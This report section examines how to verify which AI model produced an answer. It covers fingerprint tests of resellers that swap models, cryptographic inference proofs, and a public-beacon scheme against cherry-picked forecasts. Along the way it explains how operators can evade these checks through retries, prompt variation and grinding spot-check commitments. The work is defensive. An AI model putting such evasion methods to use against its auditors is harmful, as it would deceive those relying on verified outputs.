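A hash on a public ledger shows that an answer existed by a certain time, but not which model wrote it or how many other answers the operator discarded. Statistical tests and cryptographic proofs can help identify the model, but limiting the number of attempts requires a further step.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A company can advertise one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 187 research papers that had used them. The team tested 24 models offered by three of the resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers to special prompts with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 84% of the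 time through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The team cautions that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model ran but doesn't prove it.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes that an auditor collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. But an honest provider can fail this test if it uses a different temperature or adds a hidden instruction.

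*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely each of the service's answers is under that model. Software then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, to account for most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. The service fails if it has more of these answers than an honest provider's settings would explain.

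With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest services. When a service secretly sent 10% of requests to another model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But it never caught one service that sent 10% of requests to the previous release of the same model, and caught it only 7% of the time when the share was 25%. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't run this test on closed models.

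These tests evaluate a service using many answers, so they can't establish which model wrote a particular forecast. An operator could also serve the right model to the public while using another for its own published answers. Someone who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can check a single answer by replaying the run, as *DiFR* (2025) proposes, but customers of closed models usually have none of these.

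### Two systems that prove the computation

A cryptographic proof lets someone check that a particular model produced an answer without having the model. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produce that text from the given prompt.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a model run produced a whole reply. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic so that every step has exactly one correct result. The proof covers every token, the random choices among possible tokens, and the rule for when to stop, so a server can't change a word or cut the reply short without invalidating the proof.

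*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) instead uses spot checks. Its system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, also converts the model to fixed-precision arithmetic and divides the computation into chunks. The operator commits to the values passing between all the chunks, and only then learns which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the chunks that connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

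| | Sable | Sampled Layerwise Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the test | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-2-70B |
| Length of text | 4,096 tokens | At most 8 tokens |
| Part proved | All of it | 5 of 163 chunks |
| Time to compute the answer | 1.9 seconds on a GPU | 13.5 hours on a CPU server |
| Time to prove it | 92.5 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Time to check the proof | 19 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 135 MiB | 4.3 MiB |
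| How the model picks tokens | Most likely token, or at random from a seed | Most likely token only |

Three of the five chunks in the Llama test were random picks from the 161 not already chosen. If exactly one of the 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. If half are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 87%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching an operator who ran the wrong model throughout than one who tampered with a single step. On the much smaller TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 4.6 minutes and proving all of them took 21 minutes.

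A dishonest operator can also use best-of-n to defeat the spot check. If the committed values alone determine which chunks the operator must prove, the operator can keep altering those values until the selection misses the false chunks. In a test on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With 2 false chunks among 25 and ten picked at random, the operator needed three attempts on average to avoid detection. Lim and Yong therefore want the random selection to come from an outside source, after an independent service has accepted one set of commitments for the request.

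Both systems still require the verifier to trust some things. To check a Sable proof, the verifier needs the entire prompt, including any hidden instructions, and a weight commitment from a source other than the server. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment. Sampled Layerwise Proofs requires an authentic record of the registered model and a secure set of starting parameters. Lim and Yong used test parameters, and whoever generates such parameters may know a secret that would let them forge proofs.

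A valid proof also identifies only the converted model. Sable's version of Qwen chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. The original model's forecasting record would not automatically apply to the converted one.

Neither system suits a company that wants to keep its weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal all the weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. But Solberg says a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and doesn't check random sampling.

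### Proving the tenth run

None of these proofs limits how often an operator runs the model. At the speeds in Sable's tests, an operator could generate ten answers in 19 seconds, choose one, and spend 92.5 seconds proving only that one. The proof would be valid because the committed model did produce the answer.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that spot-checks models in their ordinary form, without converting them to whole numbers. The system's guarantee explicitly excludes a provider that keeps retrying with new random numbers of its own.

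Sable partly prevents retries by hashing the weight commitment, the prompt, the settings and a nonce, which is a random number the client chooses, to get the random seed. A server therefore can't pick the seed for a customer who asks once. It could refuse to answer until the customer sends a nonce that produces a favorable output, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. But a company publishing its own forecasts is both client and server, and can try as many nonces as it wants.

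### Taking the seed from a public source

The operator would lose this choice if the nonce came from a public source after the operator had committed to everything else. None of these papers describes the scheme below, which is this report's own derivation from published parts.

It needs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable values on a fixed schedule. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use one that produces a value every three seconds. Several organisations run it jointly, and nobody can predict or choose a value unless enough of them collude. The scheme would work as follows:

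1. The operator records the weight commitment, the exact prompt, the settings and the software version, and adds a salt.
2. It publishes a hash of this record with an independent timestamp, and names a later beacon round.
3. Once the beacon publishes that round's value, the operator hashes the value together with the commitment to get the seed.
4. The operator runs the model with this seed, then publishes the answer, the record and a proof of the run.
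5. Readers check the timestamp, recalculate the seed and verify the proof. They reject an answer from any other seed.

Sable would need little change, because the beacon value could replace the client's nonce. Bitcoin timestamps can be delayed, so an operator who uses one should name a beacon round at least several hours later.

Suppose an operator wants to publish a "yes" that its model gives only 5% of the time. If the operator could draw 60 answers and publish any one of them, it would have a 95% chance of getting a "yes". Under this scheme, one commitment gives it a 5% chance, and rerunning the model with the same seed gives the same answer.

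Karamuk and colleagues use the same order of events for a different purpose. In their protocol, NoCherry, the owner of a private dataset commits to every item, and a later beacon value determines which items the owner must show an auditor. The owner therefore can't show the auditor only the good ones.

### Why each seed must give one answer

The scheme fails if the same seed can lead to different answers. The repeated Feynman prompt showed that ordinary software can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. When Lim and Yong repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input, 4 of 20 repeats differed from the first. An operator could rerun the committed seed until a rounding difference changed the answer, then claim that any version was the correct one.

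Whole-number arithmetic like Sable's prevents this, and so does software that always adds numbers in the same order. If the weights are public, readers could rerun the model themselves instead of using the proof, provided their software and hardware give identical results.

A proof that tolerates small differences gives the operator more room to alter the answer. At Song's default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. These thresholds suit Song's aim of catching providers that save money with a cheaper model, but not forecasts, where changing one token can turn "yes" into "no". The thresholds are adjustable, but lowering them from 50% to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

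### Choosing the prompt instead of the seed

An operator who can't choose the seed can still vary the prompt. Even adding a comma creates a new commitment and therefore a new seed. The operator could commit to 60 almost identical prompts, wait for the beacon, run them all and reveal only a favourable one. That run would pass every check, and the operator would again have about a 95% chance of getting an answer the model gives 5% of the time.

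Someone therefore has to count the commitments. Karamuk and colleagues have independent servers accept only one commitment under each agreed name, which could be the title of a forecasting question. After the beacon round, the auditor asks the servers what the owner registered under that name. An incomplete audit counts as a failure, so the owner can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest. However, a real server failure can cause an honest owner to fail the audit.

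An operator could get around this rule by using several identities, as on a prediction ledger. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues rely on organisers to invite each institution and give it one identity. A fee for each commitment would also discourage extra attempts. Proofs alone cost too little to do so, since at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token Sable proof, proving all 60 answers would cost less than four dollars.

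Even an operator limited to one commitment can privately test different wordings until one makes the model answer "yes" 80% of the time, then commit to that wording. The beacon makes the final draw random, but the draw still has an 80% chance of producing "yes".

Always taking the most likely token makes this search more effective, because the answer doesn't depend on a seed and the operator can see exactly what each prompt produces before committing. For random sampling, the table assumes that a neutral prompt gives "yes" 5% of the time. When the model always takes the most likely token, the table assumes instead that each wording independently has a 5% chance of producing "yes".

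| Rule | What the operator does | Chance of a "yes" to publish |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Draws 60 samples | 95% |
| Public seed, commitments not counted | Commits to 60 neutral prompts | 95% |
| Most likely token, one commitment | Privately tests 60 wordings first | 95% |
| Public seed, one commitment | Finds a wording that gives "yes" 80% of the time | 80% |
| Public seed, one commitment, neutral prompt set by someone else | Runs it once | 5% |

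The best protection against a tailored prompt is for someone else to write it. A tournament organiser could send the same text to every model, although this would measure the model rather than the operator's skill at prompting. Or the operator could commit to a model and a general template before the organiser reveals the question. The operator could still choose a template that favours dramatic answers, but couldn't tailor the wording to an unseen question. Preregistering an analysis for a language model that doesn't exist yet relies on the same idea.

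For a question that is already public, the operator could publish 100 reasonable wordings, run them all with public seeds and report how many wordings led to each answer. Readers could then see whether the answer depends on the wording and check the list for bias.

Operators of forecasting systems could also bias an answer through the news articles that prompts often include. An operator could commit to a prompt with a neutral question and only articles that point towards "yes". A proof would show that the model received those articles, but not that they were true or representative. To prevent this, the operator would also have to fix the search method in advance and have someone independent run it or record the results.

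As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have deployed the full scheme for model answers. The current version of NoCherry has not been used in production, though its developers plan to use it for a video benchmark shared between institutions. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside beacon value, but it lacks the registration service that would limit each request to one set of commitments. Their employer, TrueOpen, intends to use the protocol in a network for running AI models.
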